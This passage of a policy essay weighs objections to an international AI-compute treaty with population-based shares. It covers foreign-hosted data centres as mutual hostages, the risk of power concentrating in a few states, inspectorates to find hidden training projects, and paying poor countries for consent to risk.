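Friedman objects that worldwide participation would not be "surprisingly easy", because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and other suppliers have their own interests and leverage and would bargain over security guarantees, technology and exemptions. This is a strong objection to a deal between two governments alone, but a weaker argument for population shares, because the countries he names have leverage for reasons other than population.

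*Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, quotes a scenario in which China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia. If the agreement failed, each power could easily seize or destroy the other's computers. In return for hosting them, Canada and Mongolia would receive money, jobs and a share of the AI economy.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters agreeing to their country's role in the plan. Zvi replies that this would not be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics worked. Friedman thinks the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient territory instead of sovereign states. Under population shares, Mongolia would receive less than half a unit, worth about $110 million a year, which seems very little for becoming a military target. Its government would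 have to negotiate a separate payment.

The plan would also let companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. This could give other states more influence than a payment would. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks why China or the United States would let those states cast the deciding vote. A commenter on the essay argues that the governments and companies that hold power could negotiate among themselves and leave everyone else with none.

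One of the plan's authors replied that its transparency and wider access to frontier AI were meant to prevent such a concentration of power, and invited critics to suggest a better structure. Population shares would improve on the plan in one respect, because the treaty would give each state a definite entitlement and everyone could see if it was not honoured. The United States and China could still break the treaty, but they would find it harder to pretend that they had promised a smaller payment.

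The two powers may also need more help as the technology spreads. Astral Codex Ten warns that better chips and algorithms could eventually let people train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns. Controlling a few companies would then not be enough, and governments everywhere would have to look for hidden projects. Steady payments could give them a reason to build inspectorates beforehand. If only the two powers had signed, they would have to negotiate with almost 200 governments when they had the least time.

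### Paying for consent to a danger

Another criticism is that the scheme would buy poor countries' consent to a danger they might otherwise oppose. A government in debt could vote for a limit of 1,000 units because it needed the income, even if most of its citizens wanted a limit of 100. Rich countries could then present its vote as evidence that the world had accepted the risk.

This objection depends partly on what would happen without the treaty. If developers would otherwise create 1,500 units of risk, a state that accepts a limit of 1,000 units gets both money and greater safety. If public opposition would have stopped most of the work, the treaty would give developers permission they could not otherwise have obtained. Governments will disagree about which is more likely, and the AI powers have a reason to exaggerate how much risk they would create without a treaty.

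Negotiators could reduce the problem by agreeing on the global limit before they discussed prices and payments. A better safeguard would be to pay every member a fixed sum per person for several years, whatever limit the members chose and however each one voted. A poor government could then support a lower limit without losing money.
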